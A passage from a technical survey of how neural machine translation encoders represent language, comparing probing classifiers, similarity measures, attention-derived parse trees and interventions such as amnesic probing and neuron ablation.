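SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA all subtract the average state first, but an ordinary cosine does not. This matters because anisotropy gives a model's vectors a shared direction, which inflates their cosines. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (100, 100) to both gives (101, 100) and (100, 101), whose cosine is

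$$\frac{101\cdot 100 + 100\cdot 101}{101^2 + 100^2} = \frac{20200}{20201} \approx 0.99995$$

Adding the same large vector to every encoder state leaves the distances between states unchanged but brings their cosines close to 1. Mathewson found that the states for "water" in 29 languages had cosines above 0.93, even between unrelated language families. We can't tell whether that is high without knowing the cosines between states for unrelated words.

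The simplest correction is to subtract the mean of all the states, but this doesn't necessarily restore the original cosines. In the example, the mean of the two shifted vectors is (100.5, 100.5), and subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. A corrected cosine therefore depends on which other states are included in the mean.

A stronger correction, called All-But-The-Top, also removes the few directions in which the states vary most. Mathewson applied it to NLLB-200 and measured how similar each concept's states were across languages. The average cosine was 0.72 with no directions removed, 0.59 with one removed and 0.56 with ten. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. Such rankings are therefore more reliable than the cosines. Removing dominant directions may also discard real linguistic information.

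### Concepts and language shifts in NLLB-200

To find out whether the encoder organises words mainly by meaning or by language, Mathewson modelled the state for each of his 101 concepts in each of the 135 languages as a sum:

$$v_{c,k} = m + a_c + b_k + r_{c,k}$$

Here $v_{c,k}$ is the state for concept $c$ in language $k$, and $m$ is the average of all the states. The vector $a_c$ is the average state for concept $c$ minus $m$, and $b_k$ is the average state for language $k$ minus $m$. The state for French "eau" is the overall average plus a "water" vector, a French vector and a remainder $r_{c,k}$ specific to that word. Because every concept appears in every language, the variance divides exactly into these parts.

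Mathewson ran the analysis on isolated words and again with each word placed in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river". He also calculated a concept separation score, which divides the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between languages' words for the same concept. Randomly reassigning the concept labels gave a score of 1.01.

| | Isolated words | English frame |
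|---|---|---|
| Variance from concepts | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Variance from language shifts | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remaining variance | 29.6% | 31.8% |
| Concept separation, original states | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Concept separation, language means subtracted | 2.46 | 2.69 |

For isolated words, subtracting each language's mean raised concept separation from 1.15 to 2.46. Mathewson concluded that the encoder places words in a shared conceptual space that language-specific shifts partly hide. But each language's mean includes both the overall mean and the language's shift from it. Subtracting only the overall mean raised the score to 1.76, so nearly half of the improvement comes from correcting anisotropy and the rest from removing differences between languages.

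The English frame makes languages look more alike because every word attends to the same English context, so the 3.8% share for language shifts partly results from the experimental setup. Isolated words avoid this problem but have no context to resolve ambiguities, such as whether "bark" means the covering of a tree or the sound a dog makes.

Mathewson compared the encoder's layers using a balanced set of 39 languages and the English frame. The average cosine between languages' states for the same concept rose from 0.35 after the first of the 12 layers to 0.86 after the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 after the last. Concept separation rose most steeply at the seventh layer. Between the seventh and eleventh layers, distances between words for the same concept shrank by 43%, while distances between concepts stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the languages really converge across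 these layers.

The drop at the last layer is less informative. Distances within and between concepts both grew by nearly half, so much of the drop may reflect a general spreading of the states. However, pronouns and verbs diverged across languages, while nouns such as "rain" and "dog" did not. Mathewson suggested that the last layer prepares grammatical details for the decoder, but did not test this. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of languages. After subtracting language means, concept separation at the last layer was 4.01 for the 39 languages and 2.69 for all 135.

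Several controls make it unlikely that the shared structure comes from similar spelling. When Mathewson compared only languages with different scripts, subtracting language means raised concept separation for isolated words from 1.15 to 2.60. Spelling similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in how closely concepts aligned among the 92 languages in Latin script, while semantic category explained 25% across all 135 languages. Spelling mattered for international words like "coffee" and "radio", which aligned more closely than the basic concepts (0.89 against 0.80).

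The encoder also reflected how languages are related, as in the earlier SVCCA study, but Mathewson could compare the distances between languages' states with an outside measure, the difference in how their words sound. Within subfamilies such as Romance or Slavic, the two had a rank correlation of 0.65. For pairs with different scripts, the correlation was still 0.57. It almost disappeared between unrelated families, where nearly all words sound different and the outside measure barely separates one language pair from another.

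The additive model also shows a flaw in a popular test of analogies, which checks whether the difference between "man" and "woman" points in the same direction in every language. Subtracting one state from another in the same language cancels that language's shift, and if the two concepts are far apart, their differences will point in similar directions anyway. As a result, unrelated pairs such as "tree" and "red" scored slightly higher than related pairs, averaging 0.86 against 0.82. After Mathewson removed the concept and language averages, the remainders for the two words of a related pair had an average cosine of 0.17, compared with about zero for unrelated pairs. Languages therefore do alter related words in similar ways, which the original test could not have shown.

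All these results come from one model, a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 that Meta distilled from a larger model, meaning that it was trained partly to imitate the larger one. Larger versions may organise concepts differently. Mathewson also did not test an untrained encoder. For concepts, the comparison across scripts partly makes up for this, because nothing would lead an untrained encoder to place the Greek and Hindi words for "water" close together. The comparison does not help with the language shifts. NLLB's input includes a tag naming the source language, and attention would mix that tag into every word's state even with random weights, so some of the shift may come from the input format.

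Mathewson also did not translate from altered encoder states. Subtracting the language shift makes concepts easier to separate in the analysis, but in normal use the decoder receives states that still include it.

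## Where classifiers and label-free analyses agree and disagree

When an extrinsic and an intrinsic study disagree, the cause may be the methods or just a difference between the encoders studied. A few researchers have removed this ambiguity by applying a classifier and a label-free analysis to the same network. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained classifiers on the encoder states of seven transformer translation models. They also tried to read grammar from the encoders' attention weights, which are not encoder states but can be analyzed without a classifier.

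### Dependency trees from attention

The seven systems translated from English into Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Turkish had about 0.2 million training pairs and Czech 51 million. Each encoder had six layers, and each layer had eight attention mechanisms, or heads, that work in parallel with separate weights.

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The man sleeps", "the" depends on "man", "man" depends on "sleeps", and "sleeps" is the root. Raganato and Tiedemann treated a head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links. They supplied the correct root, used a standard algorithm to find the tree with the greatest total weight, and measured the percentage of correct links in 1,000 English sentences.

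The best head, in the English–Chinese system, scored 38.87%. Random weights scored 10.1%, and a parser trained on hand-made trees scored 88.22%. But a right-branching baseline, which links each word to the next, scored 35.08%. Of the 336 heads in the seven encoders, 20 scored at least 35%, and 19 of these were within a point of the baseline, including one in the Czech system that matched it exactly. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that the highest-scoring trees also linked each word to the next. These links are correct for "The man sleeps" and for many compounds, but a head can produce them using position alone. Only the English–Chinese head clearly beat the baseline, and choosing the best of so many heads on the test sentences probably exaggerates its lead.

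### Probes on the same encoders

For the extrinsic analysis, the probe was a small decoder layer that produced a sequence of labels from the frozen states. The four tasks were predicting part-of-speech tags, short phrases, names, and semantic tags. The table shows some results for the English–Czech encoder, in percent.

| Layer | Best tree from one head | Part-of-speech precision | Semantic tag precision | Length errors in part-of-speech task |
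|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 93.2 | 85.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 92.2 | 85.3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 29.7 | 91.7 | 85.3 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 19.1 |

The Turkish system, which had the least training data, was the weakest in both analyses. Its best head scored 31.8% and its best part-of-speech precision was 68.5%. Initializing its encoder with the German system's weights and then continuing training raised its BLEU score from 6.2 to 7.9.

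Classifiers and attention weights give different results about layers. The top layer of the Czech encoder has the best tree, extracted from attention weights, but the worst part-of-speech precision, measured with a classifier. The gap between encoders also depends on the method. The best part-of-speech precision was 5.6 points higher for Czech than for Finnish, but the best tree was only 0.7 points better. These results are compatible because attention weights describe where a layer gets its information, while a classifier tests what is easy to read from the resulting states.

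Raganato and Tiedemann concluded that lower layers encode more syntax and higher layers more meaning. But their probe also had to produce the right number of labels, and on long sentences it failed at this more often in the upper layers. One missing label can misalign all the labels after it. In the top layers, precision fell for parts of speech and phrases, where test sentences averaged 21 to 24 words. It changed little for names, where they averaged 13 words, and rose for semantic tags, where they averaged six. Sentence length could therefore explain part of the apparent shift from syntax to meaning. A probe that labels each word from that word's encoder state, like the one Belinkov and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

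### Phrase trees from attention

Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, built trees for 42 sentences from the attention weights of an English–German encoder. Some of the trees resembled standard parse trees, but the study was preliminary and no scores were given. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, then tested the approach quantitatively on six translation models, one for each direction between English, French and German. Each encoder had 96 heads, and training used about 486,000 sentence pairs.

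In about two-thirds of the heads, Mareček and Rosa saw runs of neighbouring words that all attended mainly to the same position. Many of these runs looked like phrases, such as a noun with its article. They turned them into trees in three steps:

1. For each word in each head, keep only the largest attention weight.
2. Treat each run of words that attend to the same position as a candidate phrase. Its score is the average weight within the run, summed over all heads that contain it and adjusted so that short phrases don't dominate.
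3. Search for the binary tree with the best-scoring phrases.

This procedure does not learn from labelled trees. Mareček and Rosa compared the results with a conventional parser's output for 1,000 sentences, counting a phrase as correct if it did not cross any phrase in the parser's tree. The table gives F1 scores, with a range across the two target languages.

| Source language | Trees from attention | Better of two balanced-tree baselines | Transformer with random weights |
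|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6–32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German | 42.6–43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9–44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

The random-weight results show that the attention trees' advantage comes from training rather than from the architecture or the search. The balanced trees are a weaker test, at least for English, because they split the sentence roughly in half at each step, whereas English parse trees mostly branch to the right, as Mareček and Rosa pointed out. A purely right-branching tree would have been harder to beat, and such a baseline nearly matched the best heads in the dependency experiment.

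Mareček and Rosa also selected the heads that gave the best trees on 100 of the sentences, which raised F1 by 3 to 10 points. This step uses the parser's trees as labels, so the method is no longer label-free, and they warned that the gains were probably inflated. The selected sets contained 18 to 32 of the 96 heads, about a third of them from the first layer. According to the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), information about one type of dependency may be split across several heads, while in other cases many heads have the same function. A tree from a single head can therefore miss syntax that the encoder represents.

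### What attention weights leave out

A head with a large attention weight on the position of "man" may pass on information about other words, because above the first layer the state at that position already mixes information from several words. The feed-forward network that follows can also combine the heads' outputs or ignore some of them. Mareček and Rosa gave both warnings about their own plots. The weights also don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5.

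Many learned attention patterns may also be unnecessary for good translation. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns based only on position, such as always attending to the previous word, and trained the translators from scratch. BLEU fell from 25.0 to 24.6 for English–German and from 31.0 to 30.6 for German–English, and neither drop was statistically significant. For Vietnamese–English, which had only 133,000 training pairs, BLEU rose from 26.2 to 29.2.

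These translation models could still learn syntax, because each layer kept one ordinary attention head and the states could accumulate information through the fixed heads. But a syntactic pattern in an ordinary encoder's attention is weak evidence that translation requires that pattern.

### Recurrent and transformer translators

Ghader and Monz concluded from the nearest neighbours of encoder hidden states that transformers capture more word meaning and recurrent encoders capture more syntax. They considered this consistent with two earlier comparisons based on task performance. The agreement is only partial, and the tests measure different things.

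The support for recurrence came from *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018), which did not test translation encoders. The first task tested whether a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". LSTMs did this slightly but consistently better than transformers, and their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of misleading nouns like "cabinet" in between. In the second task, classifiers had to identify the logical relation between two artificial formulas. LSTMs and transformers did about equally well after training on formulas of all lengths, but LSTMs did better on long formulas after training only on short ones.

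Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, tested complete translation systems by checking whether they gave the correct translation a higher probability than a copy with one deliberate error. For syntax, the error was a German verb with the wrong number. For meaning, it was the wrong sense of an ambiguous noun, such as "snake" for German "Schlange" in a sentence where it means a line of people.

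Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) later studied the encoder itself. In *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, they trained a probe to decide whether a candidate translation matched an ambiguous German noun, given the noun's encoder state and the candidate's embedding. The table gives accuracies from both studies. In the rows with matched settings, the recurrent translator also had several features usually found in transformers, such as multiple attention layers.

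| Test | What it examines | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over more than ten words, English–German | Whole translator | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| The same, matched settings | Whole translator | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Word senses, German–English | Whole translator | 84.0 | 90.3 |
| The same, matched settings | Whole translator | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Word senses, German–English | Encoder states, with a probe | 96.8 | 97.2 |

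Neither recurrent models nor transformers have a clear advantage on subject-verb agreement. Tang and colleagues (2018) partly reproduced the LSTM's lead reported by Tran and colleagues, but only with small models and about 135,000 sentence pairs. The recurrent model scored 77.7%, compared with 71.9% for a transformer with two heads and 75.3% for one with eight. Tran and colleagues had tried only two and four heads, which may explain part of their result.

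The transformer leads on word senses in every row, but matching the settings shrinks its advantage from 6.3 points to 1.0. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the encoder. A hybrid with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder scored 86.1% in the original settings, between the two pure designs, and 87.8% in the matched settings, slightly below the fully recurrent translator.

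The probe scored almost the same on both encoders when given both halves of the recurrent state, although together these are twice as long as the transformer's state. For German–French, the recurrent encoder was slightly ahead, at 95.7% to 95.6%. However, the transformer had a large lead in WordNet coverage.

The two methods also give conflicting results on reading direction. Ghader and Monz found more word meaning in the backward half of the recurrent state, but the probe did better with the forward layers. Tang and colleagues suggested that the words before a noun may help identify its sense more than the words after it.

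These findings can be reconciled, because WordNet coverage counts neighbours related to any sense of a word, not just the one used in the sentence. If "Schlange" means a line of people but all its neighbours are words for snakes, coverage could still be high, while the probe would probably choose the wrong translation. An encoder that leaves the embedding almost unchanged can therefore have high coverage without distinguishing senses well. With embeddings alone, the probe's accuracy was only 63%.

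The syntactic tests also differ. Ghader and Monz compared the small phrases around neighbouring states, whereas agreement can depend on words that are far apart. They acknowledged that their parse score captures only part of syntax. Overall, the evidence supports a modest transformer advantage on word senses in complete translators, but not a general recurrent advantage on syntax.

### Probes and similarity scores on the same models

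*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) provides a closer comparison of methods, using speech models. It applies both probes and representational similarity analysis to three trained models and to untrained copies of them. Representational similarity analysis measures whether pairs of inputs with similar states also have similar descriptions, in this case phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.

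Whether a probe and a similarity analysis agree can depend on whether they use states from single moments of speech or from whole utterances. For single moments, the probe predicted the phoneme, and the similarity analysis correlated the cosine similarity of two states with whether they had the same phoneme. In a transformer that transcribes speech, the probe did much better on the trained model than on the untrained one, while the similarity analysis gave low correlations for both and hardly distinguished them. When Chrupała and colleagues combined the states of a whole utterance into one vector, both methods showed a clear effect of training.

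*From FusHa to Folk* (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) uses linear probes and CKA to compare language models for standard Arabic and for its dialects. The models are BERT-style text encoders, not translation encoders. The probes predicted parts of speech, names and sentiment. CKA measured how similarly a standard Arabic model and a dialect model represented 2,000 parallel sentences per city.

SaudiBERT, trained on Saudi text, was the most similar to the standard Arabic model by CKA and also did well in the probing tasks. DziriBERT, an Algerian model, was the second most similar but did poorly on standard Arabic in all three probing tasks. EgyBERT, an Egyptian model, was less similar than DziriBERT but did better in the probes. DziriBERT's small training set, 20 million tokens compared with SaudiBERT's 2.7 billion, could explain its weak probe results but not its high similarity.

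Khalak and colleagues interpreted this as a gap between structural and functional similarity. Their two methods also used different states. CKA compared sentence averages, and its reported scores were averaged over layers. The probes for parts of speech and names used single words from each model's best layer. More fundamentally, two models can arrange sentences similarly without making the same labels easy to read.

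### Separable and dominant directions

Even on exactly the same states, the scale of a single coordinate can decide whether probes and neighbours agree. Suppose that each state has two coordinates. The first is the word's topic, with the value 0, 10, 20 or 30. The second is grammatical number, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Each topic has one singular and one plural word, which makes eight points. The Euclidean distance between two points with topics $t$ and $t'$ and numbers $n$ and $n'$ is

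$$d = \sqrt{(t-t')^2 + s^2(n-n')^2}$$

where $s$ is a scale for the number coordinate, initially 1. The singular and plural words for one topic are 2 apart, while the nearest word with the same number is 10 away. Every nearest neighbour therefore has the opposite number. Yet a linear probe gets number right every time, because it only needs to check whether the second coordinate is positive.

Multiplying the number coordinate by 10, so that $s = 10$, puts the singular and plural words for a topic 20 apart, while the nearest word with the same number is still 10 away. Every word's nearest neighbour therefore shares its number. The switch happens at $s = 5$, where the two distances are equal. The rescaling doesn't affect a linear probe with no penalty on large weights, since dividing its weight for number by 10 gives exactly the same predictions.

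A probe can detect a direction that separates singular from plural even when other directions dominate the distances that determine a word's nearest neighbours. The two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. They may have disagreed about single moments of speech because phonemes were separable but other properties of the sound had more influence on the cosines. In NLLB-200, differences between languages similarly hid part of the grouping of words by concept until Mathewson subtracted each language's mean.

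A nearest-neighbour analysis can also pick up a property that a linear probe cannot fully separate. Suppose that four tight clusters lie along a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, alternately singular and plural. Each point's nearest neighbour is in the same cluster, so it has the same grammatical number. But a linear probe can draw only one boundary across the line, so it labels at most three of the four clusters correctly. A non-linear probe could label all four correctly.

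Researchers can check whether scale explains a disagreement by rescaling the states and finding the neighbours again. In the original eight-point example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation puts neighbouring topics about 0.9 apart and leaves singular and plural 2 apart, so every word's nearest neighbour shares its number. Neither scale is correct in general, because how much a coordinate matters for translation depends on how strongly the decoder responds to it.

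## Whether the translation depends on what was found

A decoder can be blind to a property that a probe reads perfectly, and even to one that determines which states are neighbours. A transformer's decoder receives an encoder state $h$ only through matrix products such as $W_K h$ and $W_V h$, which give the keys and values for its attention. Suppose that singular and plural words differ only along one direction $v$, and that all these matrices map $v$ to zero. Then for any number $c$,

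$$W(h + cv) = Wh + c\,Wv = Wh$$

Adding $cv$ with a large $c$ to the states of plural words alone would make grammatical number trivial for a probe to decode, and number would dominate the distances between states. The translations would not change. In practice, matrices rarely cancel a direction completely, but they can respond to it weakly. Probes and distances can't measure how weakly, because both are computed from the states without using the decoder.

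An intervention can show whether the translation depends on what was found in the encoder. By a standard that Truong summarises from earlier research, a good intervention changes one intended property, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and tests a prediction about the direction of the effect. Few of the studies below meet all three criteria.

### Properties that the task cannot use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the training task instead of the states. Their networks learned natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so that tense couldn't help to tell the answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with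 mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with sentences that all had singular subjects, and again with singular objects.

The table gives the accuracy of a probe with 200 hidden units, where guessing would score 50%. In each cell, the first number is for training data in which the property varied and the second for data in which it was constant.

| Sentence encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
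|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word embeddings | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Across the four encoders tested, the largest difference was 2.6 points, so the probe's accuracy was almost no indication of whether the property was useful to the network.

Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on large amounts of text. With randomly initialized embeddings, the averaging LSTM's tense accuracy on the full task fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was nearly the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

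In a last experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used the task of deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on smaller encoders, while accuracy on the task stayed the same, so spare capacity may partly explain why the encoders stored this irrelevant information.

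None of these networks were translation models, and in translation a probe's accuracy can depend on what the task requires. When Bisazza and Tump removed gender marking from their Italian translations, French gender became much harder to predict. So an encoder may discard a property that the task doesn't require, but a probe's success doesn't guarantee that the task required the property.

### Removing a property step by step

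Amnesic probing intervenes on the states themselves. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. The method starts with an ordinary probe and has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the states.
2. Remove the directions that this classifier reads from every state. For a single direction $w$, the new state is $h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$, so that $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every word.
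3. Train another classifier on the new states and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no more than one point better than the majority baseline.

The repetition is necessary because several directions often carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

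As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing any directions could harm performance, whatever those directions contain. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
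|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result is clearest for coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered the score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by between four and five. The test is almost useless for dependency labels, because a state in this version of BERT has only 768 numbers and removing any 738 directions leaves very little of it.

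A probe could predict phrase boundaries well above the 59% baseline, yet removing the information about them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When they hid the word, as in BERT's own training, they found faint evidence that BERT uses boundaries. Removing the boundary information then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

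Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much removing a property damaged the translation. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundaries are good evidence that what a probe finds need not matter to the output.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They attached a vector for the correct label to each altered state and retrained the final layer. Accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for fine parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing dependency labels had evidently destroyed other information too. The retraining may account for part of both recoveries, and retraining without the label would have shown how much.

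The same method would suit a translation model. A researcher could remove information about grammatical number from every encoder state, run the unchanged decoder and count the plurals that become singular in the translation. Removing random directions instead would serve as the control.

### Gender in French–English translation

Wisniewski and colleagues combined their probes of sentences like "L'actrice a terminé son travail" with interventions. The French "son" agrees with "travail", so it doesn't show whether the English should be "her work" or "his work". The decoder could get the subject's gender from the encoder state for "actrice", from traces of it in the other encoder states, or from the word "actress" after producing it.

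To find out which parts matter, Wisniewski and colleagues intervened on parts of the source sentence and on the decoder's representations, and looked at the effect on the predicted translation. They concluded that there are "multiple pathways for gender transfer". This differs from what the probe results might suggest. If gender is present in every state, the decoder doesn't have to rely on any single one.

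The two kinds of intervention provide less evidence about individual encoder states. Changing a source word can alter every state in a transformer encoder, so the change shows that the translation depends on the word but not which state carried the word's gender. Changing the decoder's representations tests a stage after the encoder.

The study covered one phenomenon in one translation direction. The French article *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale* extended the approach to translation both from and into English and again found several paths. In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined mistakes and showed that changing the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, can reduce gender bias. This is useful in practice, but retraining can change many things in a network at once,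 so the result is weaker evidence about any particular path.

### Erasing neurons that different translators share

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) altered encoder states directly and began without any labels. They reasoned that if separately trained translation models all develop a similar neuron (one of the numbers in a state), that neuron probably does something important.

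They trained 18 two-layer LSTM models with attention on United Nations text. Three translated from English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three were English autoencoders. Each of the three learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences. Bau and colleagues then ranked the 500 neurons in a model's top encoder layer in four ways:

| Method | What puts a neuron near the top |
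|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | A strong correlation with some neuron in at least one other model |
| Minimum correlation | A strongly correlated partner in every other model |
| Regression | A weighted sum of all the neurons in another model predicts it well |
| SVCCA | Ranks directions instead of neurons, by how well they correlate across two models |

If $\rho$ is the correlation between two neurons' values over the same words, the first two scores for neuron $i$ of model $m$ are

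$$\max_{m' \neq m}\ \max_j\ |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{m' \neq m}\ \max_j\ |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

The absolute value is there because a neuron that is high for past tense in one model may be low for it in another.

To test the rankings, they ran the encoder, set some neurons to zero in the state of every source word, and then ran the decoder. In an English–Spanish translator, erasing the top 50 neurons by any of the first three methods lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by two or three. The directions SVCCA found were even more important, since removing just five lowered the score by 15 points. Other target languages showed similar gaps between top and bottom neurons, so the translators clearly depend on what their encoders have in common.

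Much of the shared information concerns word position and identity rather than grammar. The word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variation in one top-ranked neuron, and the identity of the current word accounted for 94% in another. The top SVCCA directions mostly reflected word identity. A translation model without this information would do badly at almost everything, so the loss of BLEU doesn't show that the model relies on any particular grammatical property.

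Some neurons did respond to grammar. One in an English–Arabic model tended to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular forms like "held", though it also reacted weakly to nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". Similar neurons in the French models had correlations of 0.48 to 0.69 with it, ignoring the sign. The highest correlation was 0.51 for Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense, and 0.33 for the autoencoders. Another neuron responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, where they often introduce list items, a pattern few researchers would have thought to train a probe for.

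### Changing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translation, this time using labels. They tagged the development sentences, matched each source word with its translation, and picked the neurons that best predicted the property of the translated word. At the chosen source word, they set each of those neurons to a new value calculated from its average activations for the two properties, such as past and present, and they varied the size of the change. They counted a change as successful if the word's new translation had the desired property.

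| Change in English–Spanish translation | Neurons altered | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about two points. In one example, "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the Spanish verb changed from "apoyó" to "apoyaba", another past tense, and then to the present "apoya". For tense, this is close to a convincing test of use, because Bau and colleagues changed a small part of the encoder state and the translation changed in the direction they had predicted.

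In 1,363 of the 3,235 cases (42%) where they tried to turn present into past, the altered word no longer matched any word with a tense. They called this a partial success because the original tense was gone, but the change may have just disrupted the translation. Making equally large changes to random neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

Bau and colleagues suggested that number and gender were harder to control because more neurons share the information. Spanish grammar may also make gender harder to change, since most nouns have a fixed gender, whereas a verb can change tense and remain the same verb. To make "las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) masculine, the model had to switch to another noun, "partidos", which usually means political parties or matches. A low success rate for gender might therefore reflect how few suitable synonyms exist, as well as how the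 encoder stores gender.

### Better passives, almost the same probe accuracy

Researchers can also test the link in the opposite direction, by fine-tuning a model to improve its translations and then checking whether the encoder's probe accuracy also rises. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* did this with Chinese passives. The usual Chinese passive, with the word "bei", mostly describes unpleasant events, while English passives are more neutral. "I was praised by my teacher" therefore sounds odd as a "bei" passive, but ordinary translation models produce one.

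The researchers collected 900 English passives with human translations. In 476 of them the event was unfavourable and the human translator had used "bei", and in the other 424 the human translator had used the active voice. The researchers fine-tuned three translation models on three-quarters of these sentences and tested the models on 65 others that called for "bei" and 59 that didn't.

| Translator | "Bei" used when it should be, before / after | "Bei" avoided when it should be, before / after | Average accuracy of encoder probes |
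|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 75.4 / 81.5 | 10.2 / 25.4 | Almost unchanged |
| NLLB-600M | 69.2 / 78.5 | 35.6 / 59.3 | Little change |
| mBART50 | 81.5 / 84.6 | 35.6 / 50.8 | Up by about 3% |

After fine-tuning, NLLB correctly avoided "bei" in 35 of the 59 test sentences, compared with 21 before. It also used "bei" more often where it belonged, so the improvement didn't come just from using the passive less. But the encoder probes predicted whether each passive should stay passive about as well as they had before fine-tuning. In the decoders of NLLB and mBART50, probe accuracy rose by about 4.5%.

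One explanation is that the NLLB encoder already held most of the relevant information and fine-tuning trained the decoder to use it. After fine-tuning on English only, NLLB also correctly avoided "bei" more often when translating the same sentences from Spanish (59.3%, up from 28.8%). This fits the explanation because both languages share the decoder that produces the Chinese, but they also share the encoder, so the improvement could have come from changes there.

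The evidence is thin, however, because the probes were tested on only 45 sentences, and averaging over 12 layers helps little when every layer is tested on the same sentences. Each version of the translator also had its own probe, so the results would not show whether the information had moved to a part of the state that the decoder can use more easily. Swapping the old encoder into the new translator would test more directly where the improvement came from.

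### Sparse autoencoders

Searches without labels now often use sparse autoencoders. These differ from the autoencoders that served as a comparison for translators, because they copy a single state vector instead of a sentence. A sparse autoencoder approximates each state as a sum of learned directions $v_i$,

$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i$$

and training minimises the copying error plus a penalty on the activations:

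$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(h)|$$

There are often many more directions, called features, than numbers in the state, but the penalty keeps all but a few at zero for any one word. Researchers then read texts in which a feature is active and try to name what the texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this method is most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. For known concepts, it often does worse than simpler methods. For example, in an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used the features did not beat classifiers trained directly on the original states.

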